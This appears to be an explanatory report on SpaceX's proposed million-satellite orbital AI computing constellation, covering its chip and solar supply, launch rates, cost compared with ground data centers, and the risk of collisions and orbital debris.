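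Assembly is the easier part, since large car factories already build several hundred thousand vehicles a year, each weighing about as much as an AI1 satellite or somewhat less. SpaceX would need many times the capacity planned for its factory in Bastrop, Texas, which is supposed to produce thousands of satellites. It would also need enough chips and solar cells.

The first satellites would carry 72 Nvidia GPUs each, so building 50,000 satellites a year would take 3.6 million GPUs, and building 300,000 would take 21.6 million. The higher rate would add 36 gigawatts of computing a year at AI1's original power, or 48 to 63 gigawatts at the power Musk has quoted since. The world's data centers used an average of about 47 gigawatts in 2024.

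SpaceX had no long-term contracts for chips when it drafted its registration statement, according to Particle News. Nvidia has since agreed to adapt its Vera Rubin computer for the first satellites and sells a system for orbital data centers called Vera Rubin Space-1, The Next Web reported. That gives SpaceX a suitable design, but it still has to compete for chips with every company building data centers on the ground, including its own AI business.

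The long-term plan is Terafab, a chip project with Tesla and Intel that aims to make one terawatt of computing hardware a year, at least 15 times what Starmind needs in its busiest years. But SpaceWar reported that Terafab's D3 chip would have to close a gap of five to six generations in manufacturing technology. Leading chipmakers usually take two to three years per generation. Terafab might catch up much faster because Intel already makes advanced chips. Even so, a factory started in 2027 would probably not produce chips in quantity before 2030.

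Solar cells are less of a constraint, provided that SpaceX uses silicon. Building 300,000 satellites a year with arrays of 150 to 250 kilowatts would take 45 to 75 gigawatts of cells. The world installed about 600 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, nearly all of them silicon, so Starmind would need roughly a tenth of that. Most of the factories are in China, and US tariffs make their products expensive. In January 2026 Musk told the World Economic Forum that SpaceX and Tesla were each working toward 100 gigawatts a year of solar manufacturing in the United States, which he thought would take about three years. At this scale, SpaceX could not use the more efficient multilayer cells found on many spacecraft, because manufacturers measure their output in megawatts.

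SpaceX can afford to start building Starmind. It made a profit of $4.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expected to raise capital spending from $19.6 billion that quarter to between $35 billion and $40 billion the next (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). Its AI business, which includes its data centers on the ground, was already its largest source of revenue.

### The case that it will never happen

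The astrophysicist Adam Becker told the Associated Press on the day of the decision that the million-satellite plan was "not going to happen". Wicho, who writes for a Spanish technology blog, also expects never to see it and sees the project as Musk's attempt to keep moving forward without solid foundations. Canales expects no more than a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet, because of limited launch capacity, the difficulty of cooling and the short life of the chips.

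The launch figures support what all three say about the full million, but they are weaker evidence for Canales's lower estimate. With the 145 flights a year that SpaceX is already allowed to make, at 30 to 50 satellites each, it could keep 22,000 to 36,000 satellites in orbit, far more than a pilot fleet. At 120 kilowatts each, they would supply 2.6 to 4.4 gigawatts of computing, several times as much as COLOSSUS, SpaceX's data center complex in Memphis. If Starmind stays smaller than that, it will probably be because the satellites cost too much or break too often, or because Starship flies much less than regulators allow.

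### SpaceX's record

SpaceX often delivers what Musk promises, but years late. On 28 September 2019, Musk said he hoped Starship would reach orbit in less than six months. It reached orbit seven years later, on 28 September 2026. SpaceX announced Falcon Heavy in 2011 and planned to fly it in 2013, but it first flew in 2018.

SpaceX's record is better for projects close to operation. In June 2026, it told investors that Starship would start delivering payloads in the second half of the year, and Starship did in September. In 2015, Musk predicted that Starlink would begin service in about five years, and SpaceX connected its first customers in 2020. He also aimed for up to 100 launches in 2023. According to Tunguz, an investor who follows the company, SpaceX made 98 that year, up from 61 in 2022. It made 165 in 2025.

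Given this record, SpaceX will quite likely launch the first satellites, even if it does so a few years after the planned date of late 2027. It could be five years late and still meet the 2033 deadline. It has not achieved anything comparable to what the later deadlines require.

Falcon 9's history gives a rough idea of how many flights Starship could make if its launch rate grew rapidly. Falcon 9 flew twice in 2012 and 165 times in 2025, an average increase of about 40% a year. Starship will have made five flights in 2026 if Flight 16 goes ahead in December. If its flights increased at Falcon 9's rate, Starship would make about 580 in 2040 and about 1,640 from 2036 through 2040, enough to launch the 50,000 to 160,000 satellites mentioned above. To reach 3,000 to 10,000 flights a year by 2039, its flights would have to increase by 64% to 79% every year.

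Starship's launch rate could grow faster than Falcon 9's did. SpaceX has far more money and experience than it had in 2012, and if it can reuse Starship's upper stage, it will not have to build a new one for every launch. Starmind would also give SpaceX a reason to fly often without having to find other customers for the rocket. But Starlink and NASA's Moon program also need Starship flights, and one serious accident could ground the rocket for months.

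### Why ask for a million?

A company has good reasons to request more satellites than it expects to launch. SpaceX would lose almost nothing by launching fewer than a million, because it has posted no bond and would normally lose authorization only for the satellites it had not launched. If it had applied for 100,000 and then needed more, it would have had to apply again and face new objections and perhaps years of delay.

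SpaceX also had reason to expect the FCC to approve fewer satellites than it requested, since the agency had at first allowed only a quarter of the second-generation Starlink satellites it asked for. The large number also helped SpaceX present orbital computing to investors as an enormous business. SpaceX applied about four months before its share sale, and in the sale documents it described constellations of "potentially millions of satellites".

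SpaceX has left a large licence unused before. In 2018 the FCC allowed it to launch 7,518 satellites using the V-band, a range of very high radio frequencies. SpaceX later decided to put V-band equipment on its second-generation Starlink satellites instead, and the FCC noted in January 2026 that the company would no longer build the separate constellation.

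## Would computing in orbit be cheaper than computing on the ground?

Computing in orbit would cost more than computing on the ground today. Canales reviewed four independent cost models, which put the cost in orbit at about one and a half to more than three times the cost on the ground. The gap could close in the 2030s if Starship cuts launch prices to $100 or $200 per kilogram and SpaceX learns to build cheap satellites that last five years. Even then, orbit would probably be only a little cheaper, because chips are the largest expense and cost about the same in both places.

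### What each side pays for

On the ground, a company pays for land, a building, a power connection, cooling equipment and chips. It then pays for electricity, staff, repairs and taxes for as long as the data center runs. In orbit, it pays for almost everything, mainly the chips, the satellite and the launch, before the satellite does any work. That includes the solar panels, which then collect sunlight for free. Most of the later spending goes on replacing satellites that fail or wear out.

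Links to the ground add little if the satellites handle text, but video would cost far more to deliver.

Forethought modelled the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years and assumed that the chips and servers cost $25.6 billion whether they run in orbit or on the ground. On the ground, with an ordinary grid connection, everything else cost $12 billion, so the chips and servers made up about two thirds of the total.

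A constant load of one gigawatt uses 43.8 billion kilowatt-hours over five years. Dividing the costs by that number gives 58 cents per kilowatt-hour for the computers and 27 cents for everything else. US industrial customers have recently paid an average of about 8 or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, and commercial customers about 13 or 14 cents. At industrial prices, electricity is about a tenth of the full cost of computing on the ground.

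Free electricity would make a ground data center only about 10% cheaper, which considerably weakens the cost argument for orbit. SpaceX told investors that energy for its satellites would have a minimal marginal cost, which is true once they are in orbit. But to save more than 10%, SpaceX would also have to spend less on satellites and launches than its competitors spend on buildings, power equipment and cooling.

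### How much does launch add to each kilowatt-hour?

The launch cost of each kilowatt-hour depends on the price of launch, the power that each kilogram of satellite delivers and the number of hours it works:

Launch cost per kWh = price per kg ÷ (kW per kg × hours of use)

In its registration statement, SpaceX describes satellites with more than 100 kilowatts of computing power per metric ton, or 0.1 kilowatts per kilogram. Over five years of constant use, or 43,800 hours, each kilogram would support 4,380 kilowatt-hours of computing. At $1,500 per kilogram, launch would add 34 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. SpaceX claims only 70 kilowatts per ton for AI1 on its *Starmind* page, which would raise that launch cost by more than 40%.

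| Launch price per kg | Cost per kWh at 100 kW per ton | Cost per kWh at 70 kW per ton |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 34.2 cents | 48.9 cents |
| $500 | 11.4 cents | 16.3 cents |
| $200 | 4.6 cents | 6.5 cents |
| $100 | 2.3 cents | 3.3 cents |
| $50 | 1.1 cents | 1.6 cents |

At $200 per kilogram, launch would cost less than the electricity it replaces. Google's Suncatcher paper used the same threshold and projected that launch prices could fall to that level or below by the mid-2030s. Launching a satellite's power supply would then cost about as much as buying energy for a data center on the ground.

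Tim Harper's *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026) argues that at roughly $200/kg, launch cost alone no longer determines whether computing in orbit is cheaper than on the ground, and the costs of power, cooling, radiation and communications begin to matter. Harper warns against treating that price as the point where orbit becomes cheaper.

### Adding the satellite

SpaceX has not published what an AI1 satellite will cost to build. The following example assumes a build cost, excluding the chips, of $1,000 per kilogram launched, roughly what outside analysts have estimated for Starlink satellites. It also uses SpaceX's figure of 100 kilowatts per ton, five years of constant operation, and Forethought's cost figures for computers and for a grid-connected data center. The amounts are in cents per kilowatt-hour and rounded separately.

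| | Ground | Orbit, launch at $1,500 per kg | Orbit, launch at $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Launch | – | 34 | 5 |
| Satellite | – | 23 | 23 |
| Building, power, cooling, staff | 27 | – | – |
| Total | 86 | 115 | 86 |

At today's launch price, orbit costs about a third more than the ground in this example. At $200 per kilogram the two cost the same, and the satellite costs five times as much as its launch. Halving the cost of the satellite would then save 11 cents, while cutting the launch price to $50 would save only 3 or 4. Once launch is cheap, SpaceX's factory in Bastrop will therefore affect the result more than Starship, which has been the focus of public debate.

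The example favors orbit because it assumes that nothing breaks. The next table starts from the 86 cents for orbit at $200 per kilogram and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cost per kWh | Compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite costs $500 per kg | 74 cents | 13% cheaper |
| Satellite costs $2,000 per kg | 109 cents | 27% dearer |
| 70 kW per ton | 98 cents | 14% dearer |
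| 9% of chips fail each year | 93 cents | 8% dearer |
| 5% of satellites fail each year | 97 cents | 13% dearer |
| 10% of satellites fail each year | 110 cents | 29% dearer |
| Satellites last three years | 143 cents | 67% dearer |
| Chips switch off in Earth's shadow | 133 cents | 55% dearer |

Losing a chip is much cheaper than losing a satellite. Chips also fail on the ground, where the owner has to buy new ones, so the main extra cost of a chip failing in orbit is the wasted share of the satellite built to power and cool it. When a whole satellite fails, the owner loses dozens of working chips, which are the most expensive part of the satellite.

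The last row applies to the satellites in 30-degree orbits, if their chips stop for 35 minutes of every 99-minute orbit. Adding about a ton of batteries per 100 kilowatts to keep them running would roughly double the satellite's mass and bring the total to about 113 cents. That is still 32% more than on the ground, but cheaper than leaving the chips idle.

The saving would also disappear if several assumptions each proved slightly too optimistic. If the satellites delivered 70 kilowatts per ton, lost 9% of their chips a year and failed at a rate of 5% a year, computing in orbit would cost about 122 cents per kilowatt-hour, 42% more than on the ground.

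A satellite that worked for ten years instead of five would spread its launch and construction costs over twice as many hours, but it would run outdated chips for the last five years. On the ground, the owner can install new chips in the same building, and Forethought spreads the cost of that building over 20 years. In orbit, the owner has to replace the power supply and cooling system along with the chips.

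*Orbital Data Centers: Spacecraft Constraints and Economic Viability* uses a more formal analysis and reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that orbit could compete for general computing only if a satellite were very cheap to build and launch and also combined low mass per kilowatt, a long life, high use and modest communication needs.

### What does a launch cost now, and how far could the price fall?

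SpaceX's filing cites a NASA estimate of about $2,700 per kilogram for the first Falcon 9 in 2010, compared with a historical average of $18,500. The list price of a Falcon 9 launch is now about $74 million, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*. At the rocket's maximum payload of 23 tons, that is about $3,200 per kilogram, and more when the booster keeps some fuel to land. Most of the cost models use about $1,500, which is reasonable for Starmind because SpaceX pays its own launch costs, not the list price.

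Space Insider estimates that launching a group of 1,000 GPUs on a dedicated Falcon 9 would cost about $74,000 per GPU, roughly twice the price of an Nvidia H100. At $100 per kilogram, which Space Insider describes as SpaceX's public target for Starship, the launch would cost $1,600 per GPU.

In its registration statement, SpaceX set a goal of cutting launch costs by at least 99% from the historical average. That works out to $185 per kilogram or less, just below Google's threshold.

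Whether Starship gets there depends mainly on how many times SpaceX can fly each rocket. Forethought assumed that a complete Starship costs $90 million to build:

| Flights per rocket | Cost per flight | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95 million | $475 |
| 10 for the booster, 1 for the ship | $41 million | $228 |
| 10 for both | $14 million | $93 |
| 25 for both | $7.6 million | $51 |
| 100 for both | $2.9 million | $19 |

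These costs assume payloads of 150 to 200 tons. SpaceX designed the current version to carry 100 tons when both stages are recovered. At that payload, the cost would rise to $140 per kilogram with ten flights and $76 with 25. Starship's first two deliveries carried at most 43 tons each on new rockets, so they cost at least $2,200 per kilogram, based on Forethought's cost per flight. Starship is therefore not yet cheaper than the rockets it is meant to replace, which is normal for a rocket still in testing.

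The table also leaves out development costs. SpaceX spent $3 billion on research and development for Starship in 2025. If it spent the same amount in a year with 100 flights of 100 tons each, that would add $300 per kilogram. With 1,000 flights, it would add $30. Low launch costs therefore depend on Starship flying often, as well as on each vehicle surviving many flights.

In *Space-Based Data Centers* (2026), Elbert, Werlé and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group expect launch prices to fall to perhaps $100 per kilogram. But in what they call a realistic trajectory for the next five to ten years, the price falls by only 67% from today's level, to about $500. At that price, launch would still add 11 cents per kilowatt-hour.

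### Why do the published estimates disagree?

Estimates differ partly because they count different costs. The engineer Andrew McCalip estimated that a one-gigawatt data center in orbit would cost $42.4 billion, nearly three times as much as one on the ground, according to BitcoinWorld's *Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025). The comparison seems to leave out AI chips, because the implied ground cost of about $15 billion is too low to include them. Adding Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion for chips to both sides lowers the ratio to about 1.7.

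Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* gives costs, excluding the computers, of about $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, which makes orbit 4.4 times as expensive. Adding Forethought's estimate for the computers lowers that ratio to 2.4. Futurum also suggests that orbit is becoming more competitive because Nvidia's next systems could raise the cost on the ground to $100 per watt. If chips cause that increase, they would raise the cost in orbit too, so the difference would still be $58 per watt, though it would be a smaller share of the total.

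The table puts the main estimates on the same basis where possible. A ratio of 1 means equal cost.

| Estimate | Launch price per kg | Orbit ÷ ground, without chips | Orbit ÷ ground, with chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurum | Not stated | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| McCalip | Not stated | Nearly 3 | 1.7 |
| Elbert and colleagues, today | $1,500 | – | 2.5–3 |
| Elbert and colleagues, in 5–10 years | About $500 | – | 1.5–1.8 |
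| Elbert and colleagues, aggressive case | Full Starship savings | – | 1.1–1.2 |
| Forethought, conservative | $250 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Forethought, median | $100 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Forethought, optimistic | $50 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Forethought and the Boston Consulting Group disagree most about mass and failures. Elbert and colleagues put the cost of launching a gigawatt at about $30 billion today, which implies a mass of 20,000 tons at $1,500 per kilogram. That is 50 kilowatts per ton, half of what SpaceX expects. One reason is that they assume cooling 100 kilowatts takes a 400-square-meter radiator, almost five times the area that a panel at 57 °C would need. They concede that SpaceX's much smaller design may mean the technology is maturing faster than people expected.

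They also assume failure rates of up to 30%. In their realistic trajectory, reducing the rate from 30% to 10% lowers the ratio from 1.8 to 1.5. If the satellites prove as reliable as Starlink's, this model is too pessimistic. The shares they give imply that GPUs for one megawatt in orbit would cost $330 million to $375 million over 20 years. In the same model, a megawatt on the ground costs $230 million to $300 million in total, including chips, so the orbital operator must be buying many more chips or much more expensive ones.

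Forethought's model is more favorable to orbit, though not all of its assumptions are optimistic. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail permanently each year, a rate from Meta's training of Llama 3 that also counted faults a restart could fix. But its median and optimistic cases depend on making the servers lighter and on flying each Starship 10 to 25 times, and SpaceX has yet to fly one to orbit twice.

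Starcloud's early estimate is the most optimistic. In a 2024 white paper, the company calculated that running a 40-megawatt data center for ten years would cost $167 million on the ground and $8.2 million in orbit, excluding chips and other costs it treated as equal. It assumed a launch price of $30 per kilogram and budgeted $5 million for a single launch to carry everything. Even on a future Starship with a 200-ton payload, a single launch would be enough only if the hardware delivered 200 kilowatts per ton, twice what SpaceX claims. Forethought judged Starcloud's estimates too optimistic. By March 2026, according to Canales, Starcloud's chief executive was citing a launch price of $500 per kilogram.

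*Deep Tech to Space* (2026), which grew out of a study funded by the European Space Agency, describes orbital data centers as technically feasible but not yet competitive on cost. It also calls for a full comparison that includes the price customers would pay. Most of the models above estimate only costs, so they cannot show whether an orbital data center would make a profit.

### What SpaceX has told the public and its investors

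At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Musk called AI in space a "no-brainer", according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. He predicted that space would be the cheapest place to put AI "within two years, maybe three", or by early 2029 at the latest. SpaceX plans to launch its first demonstration satellites in late 2027, so it would have little more than a year to test and improve them and beat the cost of data centers on the ground.

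The company's lawyers were more cautious. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported in April that the confidential draft filing already included their warning that orbital computing might never be commercially viable. US securities law requires such warnings, so we can infer little from this one alone.

In the public version of the document, SpaceX listed orbital computing among projects that involve "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist". It also warned that the timetable for launching 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine". Elsewhere, it said it believes its orbital data centers "can eventually achieve a lower cost than terrestrial data centers over time", but it did not say when or by how much. Unlike Musk's forecast of two or three years, that claim is compatible with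 the more favorable independent models.

Musk also has a personal financial reason to keep SpaceX committed to computing in orbit. About 302 million of his restricted shares will vest only if the company reaches a series of market values and completes data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Those shares were worth about $42 billion at the closing price on 3 December 2026. The computing target is around 800 times what a million AI1 satellites would supply, so he is unlikely to receive the shares soon.

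### What would faster construction be worth?

A buyer might accept a higher price to get computing sooner, and Anthropic's contract with SpaceX suggests how much higher. Anthropic pays $15 billion a year for about 325,000 GPUs, which probably draw roughly half a gigawatt. At that rate, a full gigawatt would rent for about $28 billion a year. On Forethought's figures, providing that gigawatt on the ground costs about $7.5 billion a year. A company that could rent out a gigawatt at the contract's rate would therefore lose about $20 billion in profit for every year it had to wait.

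In Forethought's conservative case, computing in orbit costs $10.6 billion more over five years than computing on the ground. Orbital computing would make up the difference if it came online just over six months before the ground alternative. With McCalip's higher estimate, it would have to come online about 17 months earlier, which is still short compared with the waits of five years or more for some grid connections.

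But a buyer who can't get a grid connection has other choices. Forethought estimates that an off-grid data center on the ground, with solar panels and gas generators, would cost $36.8 billion over five years, slightly less than its estimate for a grid-connected one. Even a version powered by solar panels and batteries would cost $42.5 billion, $5.7 billion less than the conservative orbital case. The gas option may not be quick for everyone, because gas turbines have waiting lists of several years, but SpaceX's own sites in Memphis were built quickly.

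SpaceX could add computing capacity quickly in orbit only after it had a working factory and was launching Starship frequently. With the 145 launches a year it is now allowed to make, and 30 to 50 satellites per launch, it could add roughly 0.5 to 0.9 gigawatts of computing a year. It could build at least that much in Memphis. The chip shortage also limits the value of adding capacity quickly, because a buyer with a limited supply of chips would usually install them wherever power was already available.

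Computing in orbit makes more economic sense when being in space is itself useful, as it is for processing satellite images. Elbert and colleagues expect orbital data centers to have 10% to 15% of the world's AI data center market by 2040, worth $240 billion to $320 billion a year, from such specialized uses and from computing that doesn't need an immediate answer. They include government data that must not cross national borders among the specialized uses. Starmind would be poorly suited to that use outside the United States, because its satellites would belong to an American company and operate under an American licence.

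They exclude live chatbots from computing in orbit because of delays. That seems too strict, since few users would notice the delays. The market for computing in orbit could therefore be larger than they estimate, but only if its price came close to that of computing on the ground.

### How have investors responded?

On 4 December 2026, nine days after the FCC's decision, the research firm Bernstein repeated its advice to buy SpaceX shares and its price target of $268. That was 93% above the previous day's close of $138.74, according to The News International's *SpaceX shares could nearly double as orbital data center plans gain momentum* (2026). Bernstein analyst Douglas Harned welcomed the licence and expected the first data center launch in late 2027.

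Investors were less enthusiastic than Bernstein. The stock closed only about 3% above the $135 that SpaceX had expected to charge in its June share sale. But the share price reflects the whole company, including Starlink and the data centers on the ground, so it does not show what investors think of Starmind alone.

Bernstein forecasts about 3,100 Starship missions for AI by 2031 and $792 billion in annual revenue. The two numbers are roughly consistent. If each flight carried 100 tons at 100 kilowatts per ton, 3,100 flights would put 31 gigawatts into orbit, which would earn about $860 billion a year at the rate Anthropic pays. This assumes that rents stay at today's shortage levels even after SpaceX has added dozens of times the capacity Anthropic now rents.

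The number of flights is harder to believe. If Starship's launch rate grew as quickly as Falcon 9's did, Starship would make fewer than 100 flights from 2027 through 2031. Bain & Company is more cautious, forecasting that orbital data centers could begin to scale up in the early 2030s. Forethought also doubts that they will provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but thinks they could house much of the new capacity built later in the 2030s.

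## What would a million satellites do to the risk of collisions and debris?

The roughly 200,000 satellites that SpaceX is allowed to deploy now would fly below 600 km, where dead satellites usually fall out of orbit within a few years. The collision risk at that height looks manageable if very few of them fail. The other 800,000 or so would fly higher, where a dead satellite stays up for anywhere from a decade to more than a century. If SpaceX lost control of just one in a thousand of these satellites, dead ones would build up over several decades until they collided often.

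### Why the risk grows faster than the fleet

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. If the number of satellites in a shell doubles, each satellite has twice as many close approaches, and there are twice as many satellites to have them. The total therefore rises about fourfold. The usual estimate treats satellites like molecules in a gas:

Collisions per second = ½ × N² × A × v ÷ V

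N is the number of satellites and V is the volume of the shell. A is the target area, which depends on how close two satellites must pass to hit each other, and v is their typical relative speed. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) puts that speed at about 10 km per second at an altitude of 550 km, because orbits cross at many different angles. At that speed, a 1 kg object has as much energy as 12 kg of TNT.

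They applied the formula to all the objects that US trackers had cataloged by June 2025. If no satellites had maneuvered, two objects somewhere in low Earth orbit would have passed within 1 km of each other every 36 seconds on average. A simulation using the objects' actual orbits gave 44 seconds, so the formula's assumption that satellites move at random makes little difference here. For January 2018, before the large constellations, the formula gave 3.9 minutes.

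### How satellites avoid each other

Operators predict where each satellite will be and how wrong the prediction might be. They then calculate the chance of a collision at each close approach with another object, and move the satellite if the chance is too high. Starlink satellites move automatically when the chance exceeds about three in 10 million. Many other operators wait until it reaches one in 10,000.

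Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance maneuvers from June to November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes, according to Thiele and colleagues. SpaceX had reported 144,404 in the previous six months. Most of these maneuvers were not responses to near misses, since SpaceX moves its satellites even when the risk of collision is very low.

SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites averaged about 40 maneuvers each in 2025. At that rate, 200,000 Starmind satellites would make 8 million a year, or one every four seconds, and a million would make more than one a second. Each satellite might maneuver more often because it would have more neighbors, or less often if SpaceX arranged their paths well. Computers can handle that many decisions. Keeping other operators' predictions accurate is harder, because each maneuver changes a path those predictions were based on. Thiele and colleagues cite a study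 that found errors of up to 40 km in satellites' estimated positions just after they maneuvered.

Collision avoidance works badly when operators do not share their plans. This was the main cause of the 2009 collision between the working satellite Iridium 33 and the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251. In October 2026 SpaceX named unshared predictions of satellites' paths as the main collision hazard in low Earth orbit, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026).

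In December 2025, Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink engineering at SpaceX, reported that a satellite newly launched on a Chinese rocket had passed about 200 m from a Starlink satellite without any prior coordination. This happened at 560 km, which is within Starmind's lowest band. Days later, another Starlink satellite, at 418 km, vented its propellant and shed a few pieces large enough to track.

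SpaceX publishes its own predictions about once an hour, so its complaint about other operators is fair. But it can't make them do the same, and with 200,000 more satellites in orbit, an operator that didn't share its predictions would endanger many more satellites.

### How soon would a collision follow if avoidance stopped?

Thiele and colleagues measure this with the CRASH Clock, the average time until two objects come close enough for a possible collision if all maneuvers stop and operators lose control of which way their satellites point. For two satellites, "close enough" means within 10 m. The clock stood at 164 days in January 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days on 4 May 2026. The latest figure implies a 33% chance of such an approach within 24 hours.

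The clock counts two satellites passing within 10 m of each other as a collision, though they can do so without touching. Lowering that limit to 4.8 m, and also halving the limit for a satellite and debris, raises the June 2025 value from 5.5 days to 23, so the downward trend is better established than any single value. The value is not a forecast of a collision in the next few days, because it applies only if operators everywhere lose control of their satellites.

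A severe solar storm could come closest to causing that. Solar storms heat the upper atmosphere and make it expand, which slows satellites unpredictably. During a storm in May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit maneuvered within three days to hold their altitude. Predicted positions can be wrong by several kilometers during such storms, so operators can't tell which close approaches are dangerous.

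In its May letter to the FCC, SpaceX calculated collision risk for one satellite at a time and did not simulate the whole constellation. The gas formula gives a rough idea of what a simulation might find. Thiele and colleagues apply it to a 30 km thick band around 550 km, which holds about 3,600 satellites at the density they assume, and get one possible collision every 11 days if the satellites are not controlled. For 200,000 satellites between 550 and 585 km, the same formula gives one every six minutes. That is more than 2,500 times the collision rate with about 55 times as many satellites. Starmind's wingspan of at least 70 m would raise the rate further.

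SpaceX would arrange the satellites so that their paths missed each other. After a failure, the satellites would roughly keep to those paths until small errors built up, so collisions would not start six minutes later. SpaceX would probably have time to recover from a short software fault, but might not from one that lasted for weeks.

### From one collision to many

A collision at orbital speed can break up both satellites. For two 3-ton satellites, NASA's standard formula predicts about 3,500 fragments larger than 10 cm and about 180,000 larger than 1 cm. Satellites can usually dodge the larger fragments because radar tracks them, but operators can't see most of the smaller ones, which can still disable a satellite.

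In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais showed that fragments from satellite collisions could cause further collisions and produce more fragments. In the Kessler syndrome, this process creates debris faster than the atmosphere removes it, so the amount of debris keeps growing even without new launches. The syndrome takes decades to centuries to develop, so a first collision would not suddenly end spaceflight. Thiele and colleagues compare it to a major oil spill and say that satellites could keep working, but at a higher risk. They also cite studies that found enough objects for long-term debris growth above 600 to 800 km, and in the main Starlink band near 550 km.

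Only air drag removes debris naturally, and the air thins quickly with height. At 700 km it is roughly an eighth as dense as at 550 km, and at 1,000 km roughly a hundredth. SpaceX calculates that a dead Starmind satellite would fall from 550 km in 1.2 years and from 585 km in 1.9 years. Scaling these times by air density gives about a decade from 700 km and a century or more from 1,000 km. Most other satellites have smaller panels for their mass, so drag slows them less and they stay up several times longer.

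How long a dead satellite takes to fall also depends on the Sun, because the upper atmosphere shrinks when the Sun is quiet. In January 2026, SpaceX announced that it would lower about 4,400 Starlink satellites from around 550 km to 480 km during the year. Nicolls said that near the next solar minimum, a dead satellite could take more than four years to fall from the higher altitude but only a few months from the lower one. SpaceX now plans to start Starmind at roughly the altitude it is moving those Starlink satellites away from. Starmind's larger panels would help bring dead satellites down, but by SpaceX's own reasoning, starting lower would reduce the risk further.

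### How many satellites would fail before disposal?

If SpaceX failed to dispose of 1% of a million satellites, it would leave 10,000 dead ones in orbit, and another 10,000 each time it replaced the constellation. At a 0.1% failure rate, it would leave 1,000 each time. Operators can steer a working satellite away from a dead one, but they can't prevent a collision if both satellites are dead.

The table applies the gas formula to dead satellites in the highest belt, which would hold about half the constellation under SpaceX's March layout. It counts an approach within 10 m as a possible collision and assumes random orbits.

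| Failure rate | Dead satellites per generation | Dead between 946 and 1,002 km | Average time between possible collisions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 12 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 | 3 years |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50 | 330 years |

Because the collision rate depends on the square of the number of dead satellites, cutting failures by a factor of ten cuts these collisions by a factor of 100. But dead satellites accumulate at this height. If each generation lasted five years, SpaceX would go through ten in 50 years. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, the belt would then hold about 5,000 dead satellites, with a possible collision every 12 days. The Center for Space Environmentalism objected that SpaceX had ignored the constellation's "cumulative, multi-generational risks," and this arithmetic supports the objection for the upper bands.

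In the lower bands, dead satellites would fall out of orbit about as fast as new ones failed. With 200,000 satellites and a failure rate of 0.1%, about 60 dead satellites would be in orbit at any time, and a possible collision between two of them would occur about once a century. At a 1% failure rate, there would be about 600 dead satellites in orbit at any time and a possible collision roughly every 15 months.

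Starlink's record suggests that SpaceX could reach a very low failure rate. In its March reply, SpaceX reported only one inactive satellite in orbit while operating more than 10,000, a rate of 0.01%. That rate leaves out satellites that died earlier and have since fallen. The FCC counted two "disposal failures" in the first year of second-generation Starlink operations, according to isstracker.pl's *FCC approves 7,500 additional Starlink satellites*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere* reported that 260 Starlink satellites re-entered from December 2025 to May 2026, and that SpaceX retired another 349 that were still waiting for disposal.

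SpaceX needed practice to reach its current reliability. It lost contact with three of the first 60 Starlink satellites, or 5%, within weeks of their launch in 2019. Starmind would also begin with a new design, and its satellites would be much larger and need far more cooling.

Small debris alone could also make it hard to get the failure rate much below 0.01%. SpaceX has set itself a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that a small object disables a satellite and prevents its disposal, which is 100 times stricter than the FCC's limit of one in 100. Across a million satellites, that could still mean up to 100 dead satellites per generation, even if no hardware failed on its own.

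### Bringing down the lower satellites

SpaceX plans to steer every retired satellite orbiting below 600 km down into the atmosphere, which it expects to take about three months. Each would keep enough propellant to change its speed by at least 50 m per second, and would be able to make about 60 maneuvers to avoid collisions on the way down. A Starlink satellite makes about 40 in a year, so 60 should be ample for three months.

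The FCC limits each satellite's chance of hitting a large object to one in 1,000. To show that its satellites would comply, SpaceX calculated the risk for ones that failed at their working altitude and descended without control. The results ranged from 0.27 in 1,000 at 550 km to 0.70 in 1,000 at 585 km in a near-polar orbit, all within the limit.

SpaceX based these figures on 100 square meters of satellite body and radiator. It left out the solar arrays, which bring the total to 800 square meters, because its tests showed that Starlink's thin arrays produce little debris when hit. But it included the arrays when estimating how long the satellites would take to fall out of orbit, using an average area of 400 square meters. A larger area shortens the fall but also makes a collision more likely. If SpaceX had used 400 square meters for both calculations, the risk would have been about four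 times as high, and the satellites would have failed the test at all four altitudes.

SpaceX's case is reasonable, since an object that tears through a thin panel makes far less debris than one that hits the satellite's body. But the tests used a different satellite's arrays, so it would be worthwhile to repeat them on Starmind's.

The limit also applies to each satellite separately, however many there are. If 1% of the satellites in the lower bands stopped working at their operating altitude, SpaceX's figures imply about one collision with a large object per generation. At 0.1%, the chance of such a collision would be about one in 12. SpaceX used NASA software that models the general population of objects in orbit, so these figures do not include collisions with the rest of Starmind.

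### Where would the higher satellites go?

Retired satellites from above 600 km could also re-enter, but they would need more propellant. Lowering one from 1,000 km to 550 km, where air drag can bring it down the rest of the way, requires changing its speed by about 235 m per second, nearly five times the minimum reserve SpaceX described. SpaceX could meet the five-year rule this way if it gave these satellites enough propellant and they still worked when it retired them.

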